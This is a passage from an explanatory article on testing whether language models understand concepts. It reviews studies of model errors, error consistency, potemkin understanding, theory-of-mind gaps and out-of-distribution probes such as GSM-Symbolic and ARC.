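One example involves a program that manages proposed changes to software. On the first day, a change moves on to review because the tests pass and a reviewer approves, both of which are necessary. On the second day, the tests fail and nobody approves, but neither input matters because the program has only one possible move from its current state. A model that lists "tests failed" as a cause of the second result has included an event that had no effect on it.

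Holzer and colleagues gave 1,500 problems to five models, testing one both with and without extended reasoning. All six versions got at least 75% of steps right when following the machine. But on steps where at least one input was necessary, none named the causes correctly more than 33% of the time, even though the prompt stated the exact criterion.

Models without extended reasoning named too many causes in over 94% of their wrong steps, and models with it did so in 75% to 84%. But these figures include steps like the second day's, where no input was necessary, so naming any cause counts as naming too many. Steps with at least one necessary input are a fairer test of whether models err mostly in one direction.

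| Model | Steps wrong | Steps where it named every necessary cause and added others |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76% | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 37% |
| DeepSeek R1 (extended reasoning) | 68% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (extended reasoning) | 75% | 11% |

The errors of the first three models were still almost entirely one-sided. With extended reasoning, most wrong answers left out a necessary cause or were replies the scoring program could not read. Extended reasoning changed the kind of mistake but did not make the models much more accurate on these steps.

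Holzer and colleagues think that the models without extended reasoning mostly copy the whole condition attached to a machine's move instead of identifying which parts of it were needed. This would explain their right answers as well as their wrong ones, because copying gives the correct answer whenever every part of the condition was necessary. To test this, the researchers hid three-quarters of the machine's rules. DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy without extended reasoning fell from 80% to 32% at following the machine, but only from 24% to 21% at naming causes. A model that worked out what would happen under different inputs should have done much worse at both tasks.

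After the researchers hid the conditions, the model still gave the full condition on 71% of the steps with a necessary cause, compared with 74% before. It can't have copied the hidden conditions, so it may have been rebuilding them from the inputs in the record. The result is strong evidence that the model wasn't reasoning carefully about causes, but weaker evidence that it was copying from the rules in particular.

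*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) also found copying. Models saw example inputs and outputs and had to produce the output for a new input. Overall, 41% of the wrong answers exactly copied an example's output, and 70% did when there were eight examples. The models tended to copy the latest example. If copying also produced some of the right answers, right answers should be more common when the correct output matches an example's output.

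### When two systems miss the same questions

Testers can also compare the errors of two systems without a theory of how either one works. Two systems that work the same way should tend to fail on the same questions. But two systems with low scores will share many failures by chance. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos et al., 2020) corrects for this with a measure called error consistency.

Suppose two systems get fractions p₁ and p₂ of the questions right. If their errors were independent, the fraction of questions on which both are right or both are wrong would be

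expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency compares this with the fraction actually observed:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

A κ of 0 means the systems share as many errors as you would expect from their accuracies, and a κ of 1 means they miss exactly the same questions.

For example, two models each get 90 out of 100 questions right. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they miss seven of the same questions, both are wrong on 7 and both are right on 87, so the observed agreement is 0.94 and κ = (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. If they share only one error, the observed agreement is 0.82 and κ is 0, although each model still scores 90%.

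Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare people with image-recognition networks. The networks tended to make errors on the same images as one another, but their errors matched people's little more often than expected by chance. The networks and people therefore recognised images in different ways, even though they were equally accurate.

A high κ is harder to interpret, because systems that work quite differently may all miss the same hard questions. The measure also does not record which wrong answer each system gave, even though two models that choose the same wrong option out of nine have more in common than two that choose different ones.

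In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards, with 349 and 71 models, and on a résumé-screening task with 20. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Some pairs agreed much more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of questions and gave the same answer to 99.87% of those, although neither company had publicly described a connection between the models. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

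Such agreement can extend to whole groups of models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On 160 questions, every model was wrong. If each model had picked at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of the models. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 did.

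In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Agreement among several models is therefore much weaker support for an answer than agreement among independent experts.

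Mistakes that models share are not random slips, but they don't show why the models agree. The models may have learned the same misconception from similar text, or the same shortcut may lead them all to a tempting option. The answer key may also be wrong. To separate the first two explanations, a tester could reword the tempting option while keeping its meaning. The models should then choose it less often if they relied on its wording, but not if they share a misconception.

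### When an error is diagnostic

An error is good evidence about the process that produced it if it is systematic, if one hypothesis predicted it and its rival did not, and if the tester has excluded simpler causes, such as an unclear question. Suppose a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger has a 95% chance of giving the answer this rule predicts. A careless child who knows how to borrow might have a 3% chance of giving the same wrong answer. One such answer then favours the faulty rule by a likelihood ratio of about 32 to one, and two favour it by about 1,000 to one if the careless child's slips are independent. In the earlier worked example, a correct answer to an unfamiliar item had a ratio of only 1.63. Wrong answers can be much more informative because there are many possible wrong answers, so a prediction of a specific one would probably fail if the hypothesis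 behind it were false.

Right and wrong answers can come from different procedures. The boy who dropped digits answered 17 + 8 correctly, although his rule gives 11. Brown and colleagues suspected that he did easy sums differently, perhaps by counting up from the larger number. Language models also mix mechanisms, and a model may work out most answers properly but fall back on copying when that fails. An analysis of its errors would then describe only the copying. Testers can check for this by seeing whether the procedure inferred from the errors also predicts which questions the model gets right.

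Error analysis becomes harder as models improve. Collecting 20 mistakes to sort into groups takes about 100 questions if a model errs 20% of the time, but about 20,000 if it errs once in a thousand. Faulty answer keys also account for a growing share of the apparent mistakes. Error consistency (κ) becomes unstable too. If two models each miss ten questions out of 100, they will share three or more of those misses by chance about 6% of the time, which gives a κ of at least 0.22. If each misses only one, κ is 1 when they miss the same question and about −0.01 when they miss different ones.

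Harder questions can bring errors back, as they did when McCoy and colleagues gave o1 lists of words that all began with *i*. Testers can also measure effort by counting tokens. When making acronyms, o1 scored 100% with the first letters of words and 99.9% with the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second letters, so the rarer task was evidently harder for it. Token counts are less informative than wrong answers, however. A wrong answer such as 35 for 52 − 27 points to the rule that produced it, while a high token count shows only that something was difficult. Token counts did not differ between the common and rare versions of three of the five tasks, and a person who understands a subject well may also take longer over an unfamiliar question.

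## Right answers contradicted by the model's other answers

Error analysis compares a model's wrong answers with one another, but testers can also compare a wrong answer with the model's right answers on the same subject. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyming scheme is. It correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem in which the first line ended in "out" and the third was missing its last word. GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

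GPT-4o's other answers count against two reasons a person might have chosen "soft": not knowing what ABAB meant, or thinking the two words rhymed. "Soft" nearly rhymes with "frost" and "lost", which ended the second and fourth lines, so the model may have rhymed with the wrong lines. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no human would give this combination of answers. They call such cases potemkins, after the painted facades that Potemkin supposedly built to look like villages.

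### Why an exam can work for people but not for models

Nobody can test a student on every possible haiku. A short exam still works because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, and a teacher can choose questions that reveal each of those misunderstandings.

Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. Let X be all the pieces of text that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives 1 to each piece of text it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f\*. The set F_h contains every interpretation that people have, which means f\* and all the human misunderstandings. A keystone set S is a set of questions, with none to spare, such that for every f in F_h,

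if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*.

In other words, no person who misunderstands the concept would get all the keystone questions right.

Suppose people have only two wrong ideas about haikus. One is that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and the other is that any three lines make a haiku. The table shows which poems would count as haikus under each idea.

| Idea of a haiku | 5-7-5 poem | 4-6-4 poem | 6-5-6 poem |
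|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (5-7-5) | Yes | No | No |
| 5-8-5 | No | No | No |
| Any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables in all | Yes | No | Yes |

The 5-7-5 and 4-6-4 poems form a keystone set for these people, since each poem catches one of the two mistakes. But a model with the idea in the last row would pass the exam and then accept the 6-5-6 poem. The reasoning that makes the exam valid for people has three steps:

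1. Someone who passes has an interpretation that agrees with f\* on every question in S.
2. That interpretation belongs to F_h, because the person is human.
3. The only member of F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S is f\* itself, so the person understands the concept.

The second step fails for a model because its interpretation comes from a different set, F_l. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone exams are valid for models if F_l = F_h. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. An exam can be valid even if models misunderstand haikus in ways that no person would, as long as it catches those misunderstandings too. Adding the 6-5-6 poem to the exam would catch the model in the example. A potemkin therefore shows that a particular exam is inadequate for models and suggests which question to add.

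### Defining a concept and using it

In their first experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone. They chose 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined all 32 concepts, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The researchers then gave each model three kinds of task on the concepts it had defined correctly. The model had to decide whether an example fitted the concept, write an example that also met some extra constraints, and edit an example so that it fitted the concept or stopped fitting it.

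The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing, but these figures are not on the same scale. Guessing gets half of the classifying questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task to make guessing score 1. The models actually misclassified just over a quarter of the examples. The other two figures are not doubled, and the models really did fail 40% of the time. Classifying looks like their worst task but was their best. (The conference version of the paper prints 0.44 for classifying, but its own figures for the seven models average 0.55.)

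Some of the failures may have had little to do with understanding the concept. When generating examples from game theory, the models failed 71% of the time on average, compared with 16% for psychological biases. A game theory prompt could ask for a three-by-three table of payoffs in which every number is different and a stated number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Building such a table takes careful calculation, and a person who understands the idea could easily get it wrong. The literary prompts had constraints such as using no adjectives, so a model could write a good analogy and still fail.

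A definition may also be too easy a keystone, so Mancoridis and colleagues simulated stricter exams, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They then checked how often a model that passed answered all of the next ten questions about the concept correctly. Models did so 19% of the time after a definition alone and 40% of the time after a definition and four classifications. The researchers call the improvement modest, but there would have been none if the models had been equally shaky on every concept. The models evidently grasped some concepts better than others, and a few applications revealed this better than a definition did. Even so, 40% is well below the 82% expected of the system that understands in the earlier worked example.

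The experiment's main weakness is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. The claim is that models misunderstand concepts differently from people, but the evidence about people is a selection of model failures that the researchers think a person would avoid. People also recite definitions they can't apply. A student can memorise that an anapest is two unstressed syllables followed by a stressed one and still not hear one in a line of verse. If that is common, a definition is not a keystone for people, and a model that can define a concept but not use it is not a potemkin under the paper's own definition. The ABAB case is more convincing because GPT-4o also got the rhyme question right.

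The data on psychological biases are also limited. The classification task uses 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists hired through a freelancing site judged whether the writer of each post showed a given bias, and the majority decided the answer. Whether a worried boyfriend shows "naive cynicism" is a matter of opinion, and a model that sided with the minority would count as failing to apply its own definition. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 41% of these cases but 9% of the game theory examples, whose answers can be calculated.

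### Models that grade their own answers

A model that applies a concept wrongly may have a mistaken but stable idea of it, or no stable idea. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in separate queries whether the ones it had written fitted the concept. A model that treats any three lines with 17 syllables as a haiku would accept its own 6-5-6 poems. If it rejects them, no single interpretation can account for both answers. The models' answers contradicted each other on 11% of the examples.

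A second test used MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, the researchers had it write five related questions, answer them, and then rewrite each answer to include a subtle error. The same model then graded both versions, and should have passed the original and failed the altered one. It gave the unexpected grade 31% of the time, which the paper doubles and reports as 0.62. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong.

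Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this figure is a lower bound on how often models misunderstand. If a model rejects its own answer, it has failed at either answering or grading. If it accepts a wrong answer, the test misses the failure, so the true rate can only be higher.

The argument shows that something went wrong in each case, but not that the model misunderstood the concept. Suppose a model understands a subject perfectly but slips on 5% of its answers and, independently, on 5% of its grades. It will reject about 5% of its right answers and correctly reject most of its wrong ones, so it will disagree with itself nearly 10% of the time. The grader also had instructions to pass an answer only if the reasoning was "completely correct", so a model could give the right answer with a small flaw in the explanation and then rightly fail it.

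The argument doesn't account for failed attempts to plant an error. If the model tries to add an error but leaves the answer correct, the test counts a potemkin when the grader rightly passes that answer. The 31% can therefore be too high as well as too low, which makes it a rough measure of inconsistency rather than a lower bound on misunderstanding.

A comparison of the two tests supports this reading. The table gives the results for six of the nine models with the doubling removed.

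| Model | Own examples misjudged | Unexpected grades for own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 43% |

The two models that did worst on the first test came first and third out of nine on the second. The two rankings should be roughly the same if both tests measured how muddled a model's concepts are. Results on the second test probably depend a good deal on how strictly each model grades and how well it plants errors.

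### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or early 2025. Later studies of the gap between stating and applying knowledge have mostly tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want.

For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models and had people check them. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould and whether she will pay for the can or report the mould. It is then told that she paid and has to say whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. A later version of the paper added newer models, including GPT-5.

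| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50% suggest systematic error. The models judged Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, would keep away. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of the question about reasonableness on three models, and no model scored above 30% on any of them. They also report that people answer the three kinds of question more consistently than the models do.

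The high scores in the first column are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, because the person in every story is unaware of the key fact and the right answer is always no. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 91.8% on this question, while a version three times its size scored 62.1%. A habit of answering no would explain the small model's score better than an understanding of what other people know. If so, its poor predictions don't conflict with anything it knew, but they do show that it gave right answers without understanding what the person knew.

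There is evidence that larger models' knowledge was real. When Gu and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about what the person knew back into the prompt, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predictions of behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgements. Adding an instruction to reason step by step brought its average over all three questions to 97.1%. Seeing its own answer helped GPT-4o less, and its accuracy on judgements reached only 42.2%.

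*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) examined how much of the gap such help can close. Without any help, Llama-3.1-8B recognised what the person knew 99.4% of the time, but only 27.5% of its predictions and judgements were right. The researchers compared two explanations for this, that the model can't get from a belief to a behaviour, or that it can but doesn't do so unprompted.

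A reminder raised Llama's accuracy in predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. Adding test-time training, which briefly adjusts a small set of extra parameters on an answered question from a similar story before the model answers a new one, raised it to 69.7%. Training without the reminder reached only 37.1%, so most of the gain came from the reminder. Accuracy on judgements improved much less, and the combined score for predictions and judgements was 51.7%, hardly better than guessing. About a third of the gap had closed. Showing the model the answered question as an example, without any training, raised its accuracy on predictions to 66.0% but cut its accuracy on judgements from 26.2% to 14.0%.

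These results suggest that Llama could often predict behaviour once something drew its attention to what the person knew. They don't establish a general ability, because the same help did little for its judgements. Saxena and colleagues also caution that recovery does not prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed.

The size of the gap depends on the test. On the same stories, Gu and colleagues had found a much smaller gap for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 88.1% on knowledge, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgement. The two groups may have prompted the model or scored its answers differently. On another set of stories, Saxena and colleagues found a gap of at most 8.5 percentage points in the three models they tested. On a third test, about how mental states change over time, one model did better at application than at recognition. But even with a correct table of everyone's mental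 states, the best model scored only 42.2% on that test, so most of the difficulty was in applying the information.

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real conversations from counselling, emotional support and persuasion. In one task, models had to identify a speaker's mental state from the conversation. In the other, they saw only a description of the speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust, and had to choose which of four continuations followed. GPT-5 scored 93% to 95% on the first task but 15% to 17% on the second, below the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 98% on the first and 80% to 87% on the second.

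The second task was hard partly because GPT-4o had written wrong options that closely resembled the right one. When the wrong options were unrelated continuations instead, GPT-5 scored between 62% and 95%. Human checkers agreed on the answer for only about half of the original questions, and Yadav and colleagues dropped the rest. A professional counsellor then got 20 out of 20 right, and an expert who co-wrote the paper got 16. The remaining questions therefore seem answerable, although 20 is a small sample.

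Yadav and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning to two weaker models, whose scores rose from about 6% to 60% and 49%. GPT-5's reasoning hardly helped them. The researchers take this as evidence that Gemini's reasoning method can transfer to other models. But they had removed only the references to the lettered options, and the reasoning still eliminated the wrong continuations one by one. The weaker models may simply have chosen the answer it led to, which was usually right for Gemini and usually wrong for GPT-5.

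Newer models have narrowed the gap, but not steadily. GPT-5 judges Mary and the others far better than GPT-4o did, but worse than the older DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview. Gemini 3 Pro does well on both halves of a test where most models fail one. It is the newest model in any of these experiments, and Google withdrew it in March 2026, so the results don't show how large the gap is in current models.

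### What a contradiction adds to a wrong answer

A wrong answer alone may only mean that the model never learned the concept, but a correct definition makes that unlikely. Suppose a mimic defines a concept correctly 95% of the time and misapplies it 40% of the time, while a system that never learned the concept defines it correctly 5% of the time and misapplies it half the time. A misapplication alone slightly favours the second system, but a correct definition followed by a misapplication favours the mimic by about 15 to one.

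A correct definition does much less than a misapplication to distinguish the mimic from a system that understands. Suppose the system that understands defines the concept correctly 98% of the time and misapplies it 2% of the time, and the mimic is 20 times as likely to misapply it. Adding a correct definition to an observed misapplication only lowers the ratio in favour of the mimic from 20 to one to about 19 to one. The contradiction mainly shows that the process that produced the definition did not control how the model used the concept, so the definition should not count as evidence that the model can use the concept correctly.

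A tester can also find contradictions without knowing the right answer. If a model writes a poem as an example of a haiku and then denies that it is one, at least one of the two answers is wrong. A single case may be a slip, so the tester should repeat both questions in fresh conversations to see whether the conflict recurs. If it does, the tester should then show the model its first answer before asking the second question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved with a reminder, so it could use what it had said about Mary but often failed to do so unprompted. A model that still fails after the reminder has a more serious problem with applying what it knows.

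Consistency is much weaker evidence in the other direction. The no-carry machine would approve its own wrong sums every time it checked them.

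## Testing with questions unlike the training data

If a model applies a wrong rule every time, a question to which the right rule gives a different answer will expose the error, but asking the model to check its own work will not. An out-of-distribution probe is a question that differs from the training cases in a way that should not matter to someone who understands the subject, but that removes whatever a mimic relies on.

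The method is older than AI. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask the horse questions whose answers they did not know. The sums were no harder, but the horse began to fail, because it had been watching for a small movement that questioners made when the taps reached the right number. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses the horse as a warning for AI research in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), and proposes borrowing methods that psychologists use with babies and animals.

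A probe produces two scores, a on the familiar questions and b on the altered ones. If the altered questions are equally hard, a system that understands should score about the same on both, while a mimic should fall to whatever it can manage without its cue. If they are harder, everyone loses something. The tester then needs the same two scores, aₕ and bₕ, from people who understand the subject, and the part of the fall that counts against the model is

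(a − b) − (aₕ − bₕ).

Few of the experiments on AI models have measured the second bracket.

### Six kinds of change

The table applies six kinds of change to the sum 27 + 35.

| Change | Example | Shortcut it disables |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "What is the total of 35 and 27?" | Recognising a memorised question by its wording |
| New numbers or names | 48 + 26 | Recalling a stored answer |
| Irrelevant addition | 27 red marbles and 35 blue ones, four of them chipped | Using every number in the question |
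| Removed correct option | 52, 61, 72 or none of these | Picking the option that looks most familiar |
| Altered rule | Carry at eight instead of ten | Following the usual procedure out of habit |
| New task | Fill the gaps in 2_ + _5 = 62 | Relying on a method that fits only one type of question |

Each change to a question makes one shortcut fail but leaves the others working. A machine that adds without carrying still gives correct answers however the question is reworded, and it does so with new numbers too, provided no column adds up to ten or more.

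Testers can also do the reverse and keep the suspected cue while removing the information needed to answer the question. In one example from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a tree has crashed through a roof, and the model must say whether "it" means the tree or the roof when the sentence talks about getting it removed or repaired. Ananya's Science News article *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes a 2021 study by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who altered such sentences until they made no sense. The language model RoBERTa still chose the expected answer at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Some of its success on the original questions must have come from associations between words, such as "roof" with "repaired".

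In another test reported in the same article, Erik Arakelyan and colleagues asked six models whether one sentence followed from another, then asked again with the second sentence paraphrased. The models changed as many as 58% of their answers on data they had not trained on. But the researchers used only cases that the models had first answered correctly. Some of those answers would have been lucky guesses, so accuracy would have fallen somewhat even if wording made no difference.

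### New numbers and irrelevant remarks

GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 new versions of each, with different names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 22 scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

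| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The extra clauses make a problem longer, for example by adding a second price cut and a discount to the cost of a phone call, so the column for those problems measures difficulty as well as novelty. The results in the last column come from problems that include a remark that doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. First showing a model eight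 solved versions of the same problem without the remark helped some weaker models a good deal but did not help some stronger ones.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data. The kiwi answers fit this explanation well, since a number mentioned late in a school problem usually has to be used. Other questions are weaker evidence for it. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, but two OpenAI models answered $39, the difference in cost for the items left after the donation. A person might well read the question that way too.

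The result for names and numbers has proved less robust. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows some templates to be harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. A set of 100 templates is too small to detect a small fall reliably, so the other 12 models may still have lost a few points. However, a small fall would be weak evidence about understanding, because it might come from harder arithmetic.

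Długosz and colleagues then varied the instructions to find out why the eight models did worse. Phi-2's score recovered when it wrote a short program and a computer did the calculating, so its problem was probably arithmetic. Gemma-2b's score recovered when it had to list the given quantities before solving, which suggests that it had been losing track of what each number referred to. Only two models seemed to be merely repeating patterns from training. These diagnoses rest on behaviour alone, but they show how a fall in score can have several causes.

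Later models make fewer of these mistakes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 problems. Irrelevant context caused a collapse only in GPT-4o mini, and the stronger models mostly handled changes in wording and format.

### A missing answer and a changed rule

A tester can also change the options in a multiple-choice question, for example by replacing the right answer in a medical exam with "none of the other answers." A model that works out what the patient needs should then choose that option, while one that matches the description to a familiar answer will choose whichever of the other options fits best.

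The altered questions are also harder. Recognising the best treatment is easier than being sure that every other treatment is wrong. When a question asks for the best of several treatments, a doctor might also defend the second best. But if "none of the other answers" is right every time, a model that always picks it gets full marks. A tester can prevent this by adding the same option to questions where it is wrong.

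Changing the rules of a task does more to prevent a model from answering by habit. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 familiar tasks, then changed the conditions of each. The models had to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, find chords on a guitar with unusual tuning, and predict the output of programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. They also had to add in base nine, where a column carries at nine, so 27 + 62 is 100. A model that added in base ten out of habit would answer 89.

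A model might fail an altered task because it misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a simpler question to check whether it had. For base nine, they asked which number follows a given one. The number after 18 is 20, and a model that answers 19 is still counting in base ten. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but did much worse on the altered tasks than on the ordinary ones. It still did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, so it was not just reciting. The models that did best on an ordinary task also tended to do best on the altered version, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

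Not every altered task was as easy as the original. Sums in base 9 tend to have more digits than in base 10, and a musician may find a note in an unusual key by first recalling it in the usual one, which adds a step. But difficulty doesn't explain why the models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Base 16 needs six extra digit symbols and is hardly easier than base 11, but it is far more common in writing about computers. This pattern would be expected if success depended partly on how often the models had seen such sums. Giving the models up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base 10 for bases 9, 11 and 16 but did not close it.

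Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they suspect that people would also be slower and less accurate under a new rule at first, and would manage given enough time. GPT-4 largely lacked that time in 2023, but models that reason at length before answering now have it.

### Right grids from unintended rules

Every question in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, is meant to be a new task. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to another grid. In 2024, the best entry in a public competition solved about 54% of a private set. An early version of OpenAI's o3 then solved 76% of a different set with a low computing power setting and 88% with a high one. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

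A correct grid doesn't show which rule the model used. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev and colleagues (2023) built simpler puzzles around 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside or above and below. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the 480 test items to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for the rule in words as well as the grid. The researchers then classified the rules by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong.

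In one puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. The models received each grid as a table of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. Claude proposed finding the colours that appear least often, sorting them from lowest digit to highest and returning the second. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but it would break if someone renumbered the colours.

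With text input, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right and people got 73%. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. This gap is uncertain because the researchers could not classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct grids. It is unlikely that all of those rules were unintended or wrong, which would raise the human figure to 26%, but the true difference could be much smaller than 20 points. People also saw pictures instead of digits, so they had no code numbers to exploit.

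A model might not have used the rule it stated, but Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked. When they ran the same puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. The figures therefore measure how often a model uses unintended rules overall, and a single answer doesn't show that the model has a fixed strategy.

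The result reversed when o3 was given images. It produced the right grid only 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. It often identified the rule but failed to produce the right grid, so the grid score underestimated its ability to find the rule.

The group also ran a small test on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". The model's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles (the new name for the original ARC), and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues take the drop as a sign that training had fitted the model to the usual digits. But a row of punctuation may be harder for a language model to read. Shuffling the digits instead, so that 3 becomes 7, for example, would separate the two explanations, because the text would be as easy to read as before.

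*A2RBench* (2026) found that replacing familiar symbols lowered GPT-5's score on the benchmark's reasoning tasks by 17.7 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by only 4.0. GPT-5.2 started from a lower score, so its score had less room to fall. *PotARCin* (2026) extends the check on rules by testing whether a model can use a puzzle's rule in five ways, including producing the output grid and writing an executable definition of the rule. Someone who has grasped the rule should be able to do all five.

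### Accurate orbits without gravity

Wrong rules can hide behind accurate predictions in science as well. Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits, and his description is enough to predict where a planet will be next month. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. It also answers questions that Kepler's description does not, such as what would happen if the Sun were twice as heavy.

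Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the paths of planets, and it learned to predict them very accurately. They then used a test they call an inductive bias probe, which gives a model a small amount of information about a new task and examines how it extrapolates. The new task was to predict the force on a planet. A model that had organised its knowledge of orbits around Newton's law should have needed few examples to predict the force correctly. But when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted the model's predictions, they got a nonsensical one.

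The model was about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that even 20 billion tokens of training data did not produce the right forces. The model was trained only to predict positions, so it may never have needed to represent force. Larger models might therefore not fail in the same way, but the experiment shows that a model can make nearly perfect predictions without learning the law that explains them. Models that did better on such probes also did better when the researchers adapted them to new tasks that depended on the same structure.

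In an earlier experiment, Vafa and others trained a model on taxi journeys in New York, according to Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*. The model gave usable directions, so a passenger on an ordinary day would have noticed nothing wrong. But when the researchers added closures and diversions, it produced impossible routes. The map they reconstructed from the model contained flyovers and streets that do not exist.

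### Where newer models still lose accuracy

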